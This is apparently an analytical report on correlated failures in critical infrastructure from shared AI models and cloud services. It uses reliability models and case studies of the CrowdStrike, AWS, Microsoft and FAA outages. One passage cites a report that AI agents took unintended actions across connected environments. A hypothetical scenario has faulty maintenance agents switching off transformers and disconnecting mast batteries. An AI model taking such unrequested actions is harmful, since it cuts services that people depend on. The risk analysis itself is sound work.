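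The cascades in the incident database mostly began with the loss of electricity or telecoms, and a customer can lose either without receiving a command from the supplier's control room. Where those failures stopped, a generator, a relay, a direct-current tie, an operator or a slow process is a more likely explanation than separate control systems. Several of these often worked together. For example, ERCOT's staff saved their grid by shedding load before the relays could disconnect more generators.

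So premise 2 is mostly unsupported as it stands. Separate control meant that a mistaken command could not pass from one sector to another, but it did little to contain the failures in the records. It was also partly responsible for the missing information that made the failures in Texas and Ohio worse.

An AI agent that could issue commands in two sectors would let failures spread by a route that separate control systems had blocked. The diesel generators and direct-current ties could still limit the damage from a bad command, as they have limited the damage from storms. Operators would be a less dependable safeguard, because ERCOT's staff had nine minutes to act and an agent might leave operators much less time.

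## What separates a failure that spreads from one that strikes everywhere at once?

Separate control systems can stop a mistaken command from reaching another operator, but they cannot remove a fault that both operators already have. If a power company and a bank use the same faulty AI model, they can fail on the same morning without exchanging any data. To customers, this may look like a failure that spread from the power company to the bank, but the two kinds of failure have different probabilities and require different preventive measures.

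### Three definitions

A common-mode failure occurs when several systems fail from one shared cause and none of them causes another's failure. In a propagated failure, or cascade, one system's failure causes another's. Coincident failures happen close together in time, but they share no cause and do not cause one another.

Engineers who work on car electronics make nearly the same distinctions. *Road vehicles* (2018), a vocabulary from the international standards body ISO, defines a cascading failure as one where an element's failure causes another element to fail. In a common cause failure, two or more elements fail directly from a single event or root cause. The word "directly" separates the two definitions, because a cascade also starts from a single event. ISO uses "common mode" only when the elements also fail in the same manner. That term is too narrow for infrastructure, where one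 model error could make a bank refuse payments and a port send containers to the wrong quay.

Coincident failures differ from cascades and failures with a shared cause in their probability. Failures are dependent if the chance of their happening together is not the product of their separate chances, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*. If two unrelated operators each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given month, the chance that both fail that month is 1 in 10,000. If they fail together much more often than that, something probably connects them, but the higher rate doesn't show whether it is a shared cause or a cascade. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade when AI is used in infrastructure.

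Coincidences are also more common than people tend to expect. Among 100 unrelated operators, each with that same 1 in 100 chance of failing, at least two will fail in about one month in four.

### Telling them apart

NERC asks North American grid companies to classify each transmission line outage by its relation to other outages. Its *Transmission Availability Data System Data Reporting Instructions* (2025) include two examples involving a pair of lines on the same towers. In one, a tornado knocks out both lines, which is a common-mode failure. In the other, a conductor on one line breaks, swings into the second line and knocks it out. The second line's failure is propagated, or "dependent" in NERC's terms. The company loses both lines in either case, perhaps within seconds.

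Three signs help to tell such cases apart:

| | Propagated | Common-mode | Coincident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of failures | The cause always fails first | Any order, often nearly together | Any order |
| Cutting the link beforehand | The second system keeps working | No effect | No effect |
| Repairing the first system | The others usually recover | The others stay down | The others stay down |

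The order and timing of failures are the weakest sign of which kind occurred. NERC expects common-mode outages to occur within seconds of each other, but a failure can also spread from line to line that fast when protective relays operate. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) measures this fast spread in grid records from the north-western United States and New York. A common-mode failure can also be slow. If four operators install the same faulty update on different days, their systems will fail one after another, as in a cascade.

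Cutting the link is a better test, and for a data link it may be possible to try this in a simulation. It doesn't work for a supply such as power, because a phone mast disconnected from the grid will eventually go dead whatever caused the first failure. The proper test for a supply is to give the mast another source of power, such as a generator, and see whether the mast works.

Repair can also mislead about which kind of failure occurred. When a failure propagates, the later failures can outlast the first if it leaves damage behind, as the flood at the telecoms site in Rome did when it ruined the backup batteries. A common-mode failure may end everywhere at once if a vendor withdraws a faulty update. This can look like a propagated failure that ended when the first system was repaired, but the vendor has removed the shared cause. A customer who fixed only its own copy would not have helped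 anyone else.

### How much a shared cause matters

Engineers often install spare units so that a plant can keep running when one unit fails. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that common-mode failures can defeat this safeguard. They credit the nuclear industry with leading work on the problem, starting with a reactor safety study in 1975. The simplest way to model these failures is the beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines β as the share of a component's failure rate that comes from a shared cause. The remaining 1−β comes from the component's own random failures.

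Suppose there are n systems, each with probability p of failing in a given month. They can all fail together in two ways. The shared cause may occur, which has probability βp. Or each system may fail for its own reasons, with probability (1−β)p, and the chance that all n do so is that number multiplied by itself n times. The total is approximately

βp + ((1−β)p)^n

For four systems with p = 0.01 and no shared cause, β is 0 and the chance that all four fail in the same month is 0.01^4, or 1 in 100 million. That is one month in about 8 million years. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the chance rises to about 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, which is one month in about 83 years. Independent failures add less than 1 in 100 million to that. Even a β of one in a million would double the chance of all four failing compared with having no shared cause.

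Adding more systems barely reduces this risk. With β at 0.1, the chance that ten systems all fail is still about 1 in 1,000, because the shared cause disables every system, however many there are.

But the average number of failures stays the same. Four systems with p = 0.01 average 0.04 failures a month between them, whatever the value of β. Sienicki and Sienicki make the more general point that the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses in each domain, whether or not those losses are independent, but dependence can change the chance of several severe losses at once. A regulator who tracked only each operator's failure rate would not notice β rising.

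Suppose four operators use different products, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing and no shared cause of failure. They all replace these with the same AI model, which has a 0.2 per cent chance of failing for each operator, but half of those failures have a shared cause that affects all four. Each operator now has 80 per cent fewer failures, so the change looks like a success to each of them. But the chance that all four fail together has risen from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000. If customers can switch between the four operators, they might be better off with more frequent failures at different times.

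These results depend on some strong assumptions. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, the method assumes that every component in the group fails when the shared cause occurs. This is doubtful for operators with different model versions, instructions and safeguards. A bad update might mislead only two of the four operators, and the beta-factor model can't represent that. The alpha-factor model, described in PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, gives separate probabilities for exactly two failures, exactly three and so on, but it needs more data. The formula also assumes that every operator is equally likely to fail. The β of 0.1 is only an illustration, since the real figure depends on how often operators' AI systems make the same mistake.

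### How far a failure spreads

For a propagated failure, the question is how many more failures each one causes. Suppose each failed operator brings down an average of R others, and each of those brings down R more. One initial failure then leads to an average of R failures at the next stage, R² at the stage after that, and so on. The total, including the initial failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1−R)

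as long as R is below 1. When R is 0.3, one failure leads to about 1.4 in total, so most of the damage is the original failure. When R is 0.8 the total is 5, and at 0.9 it is 10. A small change in R matters much more when R is already high.

This is a branching process, a model already used to study epidemics and family trees. Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues (2006) applied it to blackouts in *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure*. They noted that the usual approach is to prevent the failures that start cascades, and they wanted to measure how far failures spread after that. If R is below 1, a cascade always dies out. If R is above 1, some cascades still die out early, but others grow until something limits them. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai* (2020) explains that small and very large failures are then both common, with few in between.

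Even when R is below 1, the total number of failures varies widely around its average. Dobson and colleagues assume that the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of rare and independent events. With R at 0.8, their formula implies that 45 per cent of initial failures bring down no other operator, while about 5 per cent end with 20 or more operators down. An operator could therefore see several failures stop without spreading and wrongly conclude that failures don't spread.

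Real outages vary in this way too. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) groups a utility's line outages into cascades by how close together in time they occur, then fits a curve to the cascades' sizes. On that curve, a cascade of ten lines is about 360 times rarer than the loss of a single line, but a grid loses single lines often enough for cascades of that size to matter. Because the grouping is based on timing, two lines hit by the same storm could count as a cascade, so estimates of R from such records can include some common-mode failures.

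The European average of 2.06 disrupted services per energy cascade isn't R, because it leaves out the energy failures that didn't spread. If only one in ten spread, the first-step average across all energy failures would be about 0.2.

### Where the branching calculation breaks down

The calculation treats each failure as an independent source of further failures, with R the same at every stage. In practice, one failure can make the next more likely. When a power line trips, for example, the remaining lines have to carry its load. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) shows that a branching process can underestimate the chance of a breakdown in a network of limited size. The error disappears in very large networks, but a country has a limited number of power companies and payment networks.

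A cascade can also end up smaller than the formula predicts, because load shedding stops it early or part of the grid separates and survives. According to Dobson and colleagues, two blackouts in the western United States in 1996 stopped after more than 30 high-voltage lines had tripped, the 2003 blackout stopped after several hundred, and neither grid lost all its lines.

R is also an average over very different operators, and it hides that failures spread from electricity to telecoms more often than the other way. In *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) replace R with a table of averages, one for each type of failure that can cause another. The table's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly failures lead to further failures across the whole system, then takes the place of R. If it is no more than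 1, every cascade dies out. Qi, Ju and Sun tested the method on simulated failures within one electricity network and suggested that it could also describe links between electricity and communications, gas, water or transport.

An invented example shows why the direction of a link matters. Suppose an electricity failure brings down an average of 0.2 other electricity operators and 0.5 telecoms operators, while a telecoms failure brings down 0.2 other telecoms operators but only 0.05 electricity operators. Counting the first failure, one telecoms failure then leads to about 1.4 failures in total, and one electricity failure to about 2.1. Now suppose the electricity companies' AI agents start to act on data from the telecoms networks, and the 0.05 rises to 0.5. This new route, in the direction failures rarely took before, more than doubles the total from a telecoms failure, to 3.3. The total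 from an electricity failure also rises to 3.3. The eigenvalue goes from 0.36 to 0.70, which is still below 1, so cascades would still die out.

### When a shared cause starts several cascades

A shared cause can bring down several operators, each of which can then bring down others. NERC calls this kind of outage "common mode initiating." In its example, lightning strikes two lines and the breaker on one of them fails, which takes out two more lines. The first two lines failed from a common cause, and the failure then spread to the other two.

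If a shared cause starts k failures and each spreads separately, the average total is k/(1−R), where R is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. Four initial failures lead to an average total of about 5.7 when R is 0.3, and 20 when R is 0.8. *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure with Data from a Simulation* (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, 2010) used the average number of initial failures and R to predict the whole range of outcomes.

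The formula overestimates the total when several of the k failures would bring down the same customers, because it counts a shop's lost card terminal once for each failure that would have caused the loss. In the 2006 simulations of a heavily loaded grid, about 12 lines failed at the start, and one of the two prediction formulas fitted less well than at lower loads. Dobson and colleagues suspected that some of these cascades had grown as far as they could.

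The opposite error is more worrying. A hospital with two telephone providers can cope if either one fails. If both providers use the same AI model and its errors cause both to fail, the hospital loses its phones, even though someone who had measured R from single failures would have had reason to think it was safe. The shared cause has raised R as well as k. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or sources of information. They offer no data on how often this happens, but the reasoning applies to any backup, with or without AI.

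### Isolation and diversity

Isolation lowers R by removing or restricting the links between operators, for example by blocking commands or fitting direct-current ties. *Probabilistic Load-Dependent Cascading Failure with Limited Component Interactions* (2004) finds that the point at which failures start to spread uncontrollably depends on how many other components each failure affects. Isolation does not change β, because two operators with no link between them can still use the same faulty model.

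Diversity means that operators use different models, suppliers or designs, so that one fault is less likely to affect them all. It lowers β and therefore the likely value of k, but it usually does not lower R. For example, a railway and a bank may buy their software from different companies, but both lose power if the grid fails.

The car safety standard ISO 26262 distinguishes "freedom from interference", which rules out only cascading failures that would breach a safety goal, from "independence", which also rules out common cause failures (exida, *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*). Isolating a control system can provide some freedom from interference, but it can't provide independence if the operators use the same AI model.

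The worst case above, with k at 4 and R at 0.8, gave 20 failures. Perfect isolation would reduce R to 0 and leave the four initial failures. Diversity that reduced k to 1 would leave an average of 5. Combining that diversity with isolation that reduced R to 0.3 would leave an average of about 1.4. In this example, either remedy alone removes most of the damage, but isolation can't reduce the number of initial failures, and diversity can't stop a failure from spreading.

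Both remedies have drawbacks. Isolation can hide information that another operator needs, as it did in Texas. Diversity requires operators to test and maintain several products, some of which may be less reliable than the best shared one. Buying from different vendors may not help much if their products use the same model or if different models make similar mistakes.

The two remedies overlap when the shared cause arrives over a network. If operators install a faulty update a few days apart, the first may discover the fault in time to warn the rest, and in the meantime they run different versions of the model. Once everyone has installed the update, cutting the connection to the vendor would not help.

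### A bad update at two linked operators

Suppose an electricity distributor and a mobile phone company use maintenance agents built on the same model, and the distributor powers the phone company's masts. One night the vendor updates the model, which makes both agents read normal temperatures as dangerously high. The next morning the distributor's agent takes a healthy transformer out of service. A district loses power, and the phone masts there go dead. Whether the masts' failure is common-mode or propagated depends on what the update did at the phone company.

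If the phone company's agent made the same mistake and switched off the radio equipment, the outage is a common-mode failure, because the masts would have gone dead even with the power on. If staff had blocked that command, the masts would have run on batteries for a few hours and then failed for lack of electricity, which is a propagated failure.

A third possibility is that the agent left the radios alone but disconnected the batteries. Nobody would have noticed until the power went off and the masts went dead immediately. By ISO's definitions, this is a cascading failure, since the update did not bring the masts down directly. But the shared fault had removed the backup power that would have delayed it. Restoring the power would bring the masts back, as the repair test predicts for a propagated failure. The batteries would still be disconnected, though, so the masts would go dead immediately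 in the next power cut too.

The tests work worst if the agent switches off the radios and disconnects the batteries just as the power fails. Either the switched-off radios or the lack of power would then be enough to silence the masts, so to keep them working, the phone company would have needed both a model without the fault and a power source other than the distributor, such as a generator. An investigator who tried one change at a time might conclude that neither the shared model nor the power supply was to blame. The k/(1−R) formula would also count the phone company twice, once as an initial failure and once as a victim of the power cut.

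## What have failures of shared software and cloud services shown?

Thousands of organisations already run the same security program, rent computers from the same cloud company or keep their email with the same supplier. When one of these products fails, customers in many sectors can lose service on the same day. Such failures are the closest precedent for a fault in a shared AI model, and they help show whether the routes in premise 4 are new.

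### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs inside the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sent Falcon small files describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files used a rule with 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list of inputs, and Windows crashed. The error had not appeared before because earlier rules never used the last input, and a bug in CrowdStrike's checking software let the new file through.

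CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to a US Congressional Research Service figure quoted by Business Standard, yet the crashes disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies around the world. The percentage is misleading because CrowdStrike sells largely to big organisations, which had Falcon on computers their services depended on. A model's share of the AI market could understate its importance in the same way.

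The crashes themselves were a common-mode failure, so a hospital with no connection to any airline would still have lost its computers. The crashes then led to propagated failures. When doctors' surgeries in England could not open patient records, some pharmacies had trouble getting prescriptions. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It recovered later than its main competitors because its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the number of pilots and cabin crew in the wrong place.

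US air traffic control and the main stock exchanges kept working during the outage, and there were no large power cuts. Falcon users with Mac or Linux computers were unaffected because the faulty file was only for Windows. Most people whose Windows machines were off during those 78 minutes were also unaffected, as were organisations that used another company's security product. Much industrial control equipment doesn't run this kind of security software, or doesn't take updates directly from the internet. Diversity and isolation therefore both helped, though nobody has measured how much each contributed.

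Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Staff often had to visit each one, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of its customers' Windows machines were back online after six days and about 99 per cent after ten.

This is strong evidence that one supplier's mistake can stop services in several sectors at once. It also counts against premise 4's claim that such routes "did not exist before", since this one existed in 2024 without involving an AI agent. It is weaker evidence of how a faulty AI model would behave, because every affected machine received the same file and failed in the same obvious way. A model might give bad answers to only some customers, who might not notice for days.

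### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. The company says its outage began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, with a fault in DynamoDB, a database service, at its data centres in northern Virginia. Customers' software finds DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Amazon used several copies of an automatic program to keep these addresses up to date.

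One copy was running unusually slowly, and it replaced a new list of addresses with an old one just as another copy was clearing out old lists. The second copy deleted the list now in use, which left DynamoDB's name with no addresses. The automatic system could not repair this, so engineers had to do it by hand. DynamoDB was back in just under three hours.

By then the failure had spread to other Amazon services. The system that starts new rented computers relied on DynamoDB to keep track of the physical servers, and it had lost contact with many of them. When DynamoDB returned, that system tried to reconnect to all of them at once and became overloaded. Once new computers started, their network settings arrived late, so Amazon's load balancers, which share traffic among machines, wrongly marked some of them as faulty and removed them from service. Most services had recovered about fourteen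 and a half hours after the outage began.

Customers who lost service included Lloyds Bank, the British tax authority, Snapchat and owners of Ring doorbells. None of them caused another's failure, so this was a common-mode failure among the customers, but if Amazon is counted as one of the systems, it was a failure that propagated from Amazon to each customer. Rented computers that were already running mostly kept running, so a customer that needed neither DynamoDB nor new machines might have had little trouble.

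When Amazon repaired its service, most customers recovered without visiting their machines, whereas many CrowdStrike customers had to visit theirs. A company that uses an AI model over the internet would be in much the same position as Amazon's customers if the model stopped responding. But if the model had been giving bad instructions, the vendor's repair would not undo what the company's agents had already done.

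### Microsoft, 12 November 2026

In November 2026 a run of outages in the United States drew attention back to shared software. The first affected Microsoft 365, a set of email and office services that includes Outlook, Teams and Exchange Online. Users reach many of these services through gateway servers, which pass each request to the right service. In July Microsoft had begun installing a defective fix on these servers. Under certain loads, the defect made tasks queue for the same resource until the server stopped responding. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where it was less severe.

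About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic moved from another gateway to the one that also served Exchange Online. Microsoft treats such a move, called a failover, as routine. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. Charles Lamanna, a senior Microsoft executive, first blamed an unrelated issue from the day before, but Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. When North American traffic then reached its daily peak, servers began to fail.

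Microsoft's systems automatically sent users from failed servers to working ones. With 14 per cent of servers out of service, each of the others has to carry about 16 per cent more than usual, even before any extra Teams traffic. With half out of service the load doubles, and with 80 per cent out it rises to five times the usual amount. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes Lamanna describing a "cascading failure from server to server". In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive, although El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the final report, applies that figure to North America only.

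The outage therefore combined two kinds of failure. A shared defect made all the servers vulnerable, and the first failures then overloaded the rest. Because of that overloading, the branching calculation, which uses a fixed R, would have been a poor guide.

Microsoft had divided the gateway into regions and thousands of units so that trouble in one part would not spread. This separation failed because of another fault, which Lamanna did not describe. This is one clear case supporting premise 5, since an existing limit failed when its owner needed it. Microsoft now plans to make its failure zones smaller and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

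Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as it came back, as had happened at Amazon. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly remove a change that was months old, so engineers wrote an update, took groups of servers out of service and restarted them. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) puts the disruption at 23 hours and 50 minutes.

The Microsoft outage reached several sectors, but it mostly disrupted email. In Britain, staff at hospitals and surgeries could not use email or some systems for sharing patient information. Some police forces had trouble with email and online reporting, and their national council told the public to phone instead, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Three Indian airlines had problems with email customer support. The outage also affected AI services,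 as OpenAI and Anthropic reported errors in the tools that connect their products to Microsoft 365.

Email's retry period reduced the damage. Servers keep trying to deliver a message for a set time before they give up, and Microsoft extended that time from 24 hours to 48. El Cronista reports that Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost.

### The grounding of US flights

The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. Its network contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing an old copper connection with optical fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary findings that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. A technician had tried to install a new device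 on 21 October and failed. When he tried again on 13 November, he did not know that a fault in the fibre line was keeping the device from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line.

The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised its old equipment. From about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, radio and radar links became unreliable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which control aircraft between airports. Departures resumed at 8.15 p.m. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* notes that some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working. Controllers used these to land the aircraft already in the air.

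The companies involved disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the device's maker, Juniper, says the device worked as L3Harris had configured it. HPE's chief executive also says that someone had switched on an unnecessary feature for sending messages to many recipients, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*. These explanations could each be partly true, since a badly configured device might start a flood that another type of router then makes worse. On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy cited inadequate monitoring as another cause, as Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports.

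Whatever started the flood, most of what followed was a propagated failure. Cutting the link should stop such a failure, and the network became stable once L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. There may also have been a common-mode element, because Amarillo had received new equipment about three weeks earlier. As a precaution, the FAA switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices.

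The failure spread from a telecommunications network to air transport, but the FAA used that network for its own operations, and no bank or power company lost service because of it. Flights stopped because officials decided to ground them. They did not trust the information reaching controllers and accepted large delays to reduce the risk of a collision.

Published counts of the affected flights range from 2,000 to 18,000. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November, including 9,082 by major airlines, but warned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Gulf News' *Microsoft, FAA, and Chase outages highlight vulnerabilities in critical systems* gives a figure of about 9,200 from the tracking company FlightAware. This is close to the FAA's figure for major airlines, so FlightAware probably left out many smaller operators.

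The "more than 2,000" in Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* may be an early count. The highest figure, in The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, is for flights disrupted over three days, so it is not a one-day count of cancellations. The FAA's total is the most complete for 13 November, but it is an upper limit on the cancellations the ground stop caused that day.

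### Seven outages in six days

JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, the National Security Agency (NSA), Apple and Workday, which supplies payroll and personnel software, also had outages between 12 and 17 November. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that the week's events were "not a coincidence". US officials said they had no evidence of a link between them. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack or AI agents as the cause of its outage, and Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the FAA's, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

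The JPMorgan outage shows how a single failure can look like several. A software bug at the bank delayed transactions on 16 November. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and the payment service Zelle complained too, so public outage trackers seemed to show several institutions failing together. Gulf News reports that Bank of America's systems and Zelle's network were working normally. Payments to or from Chase accounts were late, so the failure propagated one step but stayed within finance.

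Whether seven outages in six days is surprising depends on how many organisations could have been on the list. Suppose 100 organisations each have one outage a year serious enough for national news, at random times. Six days would then bring 1.6 such outages on average, and the chance of seven or more would be about 1 in 640. A year has about 61 six-day periods, so this would happen about once a decade. With 200 organisations, the chance would be about 1 in 20, or about three times a year.

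Nobody has a good count of such organisations, so we can conclude little from the timing alone. Journalists were also paying more attention after the first two failures. Protos (2026) included an outage of about an hour on a National Weather Service website, which might have attracted little notice in another week.

### Did hurried patching raise the risk?

Some security specialists suggested an explanation for the outages that does not require a direct link between them. AI systems are finding software flaws faster than companies can safely repair them, so companies may be installing more patches with less testing. Attackers also use AI, which gives defenders less time. Business Standard notes that organisations still need time to install patches, and that railways and energy companies cannot simply switch off their systems to do so.

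If this were happening, it could raise every organisation's chance of an outage without giving any two of them the same fault. In the example above, doubling each organisation's outage rate has the same effect as doubling the number of organisations, so coincident failures would produce a cluster like November's about three times a year instead of once a decade.

The causes reported for the seven outages give this explanation little support. Microsoft's defect did come from a fix, but the company installed that fix over several weeks and then ran it for months, which does not suggest an emergency patch. The tests missed the defect because they used the wrong hardware and traffic, and a slower release might not have corrected that. At the FAA, the technician was replacing equipment because the old copper line was due to go out of service. He may well have been in a hurry, but he was not repairing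 a flaw that an AI system had found.

A test of Workday's disaster recovery site caused its problems, according to a customer message quoted by Hindustan Times. Services at the backup site unexpectedly connected to live databases, and Workday shut customers out to protect their data. JPMorgan's bug could have arrived with a recent patch or existed for years. United lost web applications that help pilots with an aircraft's weight and balance, but the cause is unclear from the reports.

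The failures at the NSA and Apple are the best candidates for ones caused by rushed fixes to flaws that AI found. Apple blamed an internal update but didn't say whether it was for security. The NSA blamed scheduled maintenance, and a congressional source told Fox News that it was "merely ordinary patching". Staff can have too little time to test even a scheduled patch, but neither organisation has said that it was rushing or that AI had found the flaw it was fixing.

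Hurried patching therefore does not explain the week as a whole, though it may have contributed to one or two of the outages. Better evidence would be the rate at which outages followed security updates, before and after AI systems began finding flaws in large numbers. If that rate stayed the same while outages rose, the extra work of more updates would be the problem. A higher rate would suggest that companies were testing less.

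The CrowdStrike failure is a better example of the danger than anything that happened in November 2026. To respond quickly to new attacks, CrowdStrike sent its detection files to all customers at once, without first trying them on a small group. As a result, a mistake in one file caused millions of crashes. This happened two years before anyone blamed AI for hurried patching.

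## Where do the same models and agents already work in several sectors?

Failures at CrowdStrike and Amazon each disrupted several sectors in a single day because the companies already had customers in all of them. Premise 3 is that the same general-purpose AI models and agents will similarly be at work in several sectors.

Premise 3 requires that at least two sectors use the same model, supplier or agent platform. It is not enough that every sector uses AI. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade. The energy industry has also long applied machine learning to readings from sensors, meters and power plants. But most of those older models did one job with one industry's data, so a fault in a bank's fraud model had no counterpart at an electricity company.

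### What operators have deployed

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, received 811 applications to connect new power stations and batteries in a round that closed in April 2026. It accepted 715 for study, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). To help read the paperwork, it uses HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project that picks out parts of documents that need a closer look, as PJM (2026) explained in an earlier announcement. The studies take one to two years, so a mistake by HyperQ might delay a new power station but couldn't switch off an existing one.

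The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has piloted an AI tool that helps staff review requests to take a line or power station out of service for maintenance. Staff check every request because a wrong detail can cause trouble on the live grid. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe the pilot in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. The tool, Genie, from the software company OATI, uses a large language model to spot anomalies in the requests and recommend next steps, and the operators make the final decision. OATI advertises Genie as agentic AI, but in this pilot it only advises, so a product described as an agent may not have write access.

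In January 2026, MISO announced that it would work with Microsoft on a data platform for predicting grid conditions, according to the American Public Power Association.

In finance, AI is moving from scoring payments to making them. Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in Financial Services* (2026), based on a presentation by a Mastercard executive, mentions a first "agentic payment" in Australia, in which software buys something on a customer's behalf. Deutsche Bank's research analysts use an assistant, DB Lumina, to search documents and draft text.

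The freight broker C.H. Robinson has agents that read shippers' emails, quote prices and enter orders. DHL Supply Chain uses agents from HappyRobot to phone drivers and arrange delivery appointments. In communications, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an agent in March 2025 that looks for faults in the mobile network and can correct them. Verizon has given its customer service staff an assistant that suggests answers.

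| Sector | Operator | System | Model or platform disclosed | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | PJM | HyperQ | Google Cloud and Google DeepMind | Reads, recommends |
| Electricity | California ISO | Genie (pilot) | Unnamed language model in OATI's data centres | Reads, recommends |
| Electricity | MISO | Data platform | Microsoft Azure and Foundry | Reads, forecasts |
| Finance | Mastercard | Agentic payments | None named | Acts |
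| Finance | Deutsche Bank | DB Lumina | Google Gemini | Reads, drafts |
| Logistics | C.H. Robinson | Quoting and order agents | Microsoft Azure AI | Acts |
| Logistics | DHL Supply Chain | Phone and email agents | HappyRobot | Acts |
| Communications | Deutsche Telekom | RAN Guardian | Google Gemini 2.0 | Recommends, acts |
| Communications | Verizon | Customer service assistant | Google Gemini | Recommends |

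Nearly all of this information comes from companies with a product to sell or a project to justify. Companies are also quicker to announce a pilot than its end, so some of these systems may no longer be in use. Nine examples can show that an overlap exists, but not how common it is.

In these examples, the software takes actions in payments, freight and mobile networks but only forecasts or advises in electricity. If that is the general pattern, AI errors can so far only indirectly affect electricity, the sector where most recorded cascades began.

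### One agent, one model or one cloud

Systems in two sectors can overlap in three ways. One agent can have access to both, separate agents can use the same model, or separate models can run on the same company's cloud.

None of the nine operators reports an agent with access to control systems in two sectors. This is weak evidence that no such agent exists, because a company with one might not announce it. Payment agents come closest, since an agent that orders and pays for goods sends instructions to both a haulier and a payment network. But it has only a customer's access to each. It can buy the wrong thing, but it can't change how the network approves payments or where the haulier sends its lorries. Many customers' agents would have to make the same mistake at the same time to cause problems for either company.

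An agent with an operator's access in two sectors is most likely to appear at a supplier that runs computer systems for both. Kyndryl is one such supplier and has customers in every regulated industry. According to the Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the IT Infrastructure Sector* (2026), based on a presentation by Kyndryl's head of strategy, Kris Lovejoy, agents have taken unintended actions across connected environments. It is unclear from the paper whether any of those environments belonged to different customers.

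Separate agents are documented as using Gemini in both communications (Deutsche Telekom and Verizon) and finance (Deutsche Bank). Gemini is a family of models, though, and Google replaces its versions often, so two companies that both use Gemini may have versions released a year apart. Their agents may also have different instructions and data.

There is only indirect evidence that the electricity sector uses the same models as other sectors. Google Cloud and Google DeepMind supply the technology behind Tapestry's work for PJM, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Taps Google and Tapestry to Use AI for Grid Interconnection Planning*. DeepMind makes Gemini, so HyperQ may well use it, but DeepMind also makes specialised models. The evidence for Genie is weaker. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan mention the model behind ChatGPT, but only as an example of the technology. OATI said it would evaluate and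 select models with California ISO, but didn't name any.

The use of one cloud by several sectors is the best documented of the three. Google's cloud serves PJM, Deutsche Telekom and Deutsche Bank, and Microsoft's serves MISO and C.H. Robinson. Microsoft's *DTECH 2026* also lists grid products from Hitachi Energy, Itron and Schneider Electric that incorporate its cloud or AI services, and each of these companies sells to many utilities. OATI, by contrast, runs Genie in its private data centres, according to its *Latitude Media*, a post about press coverage of the California pilot.

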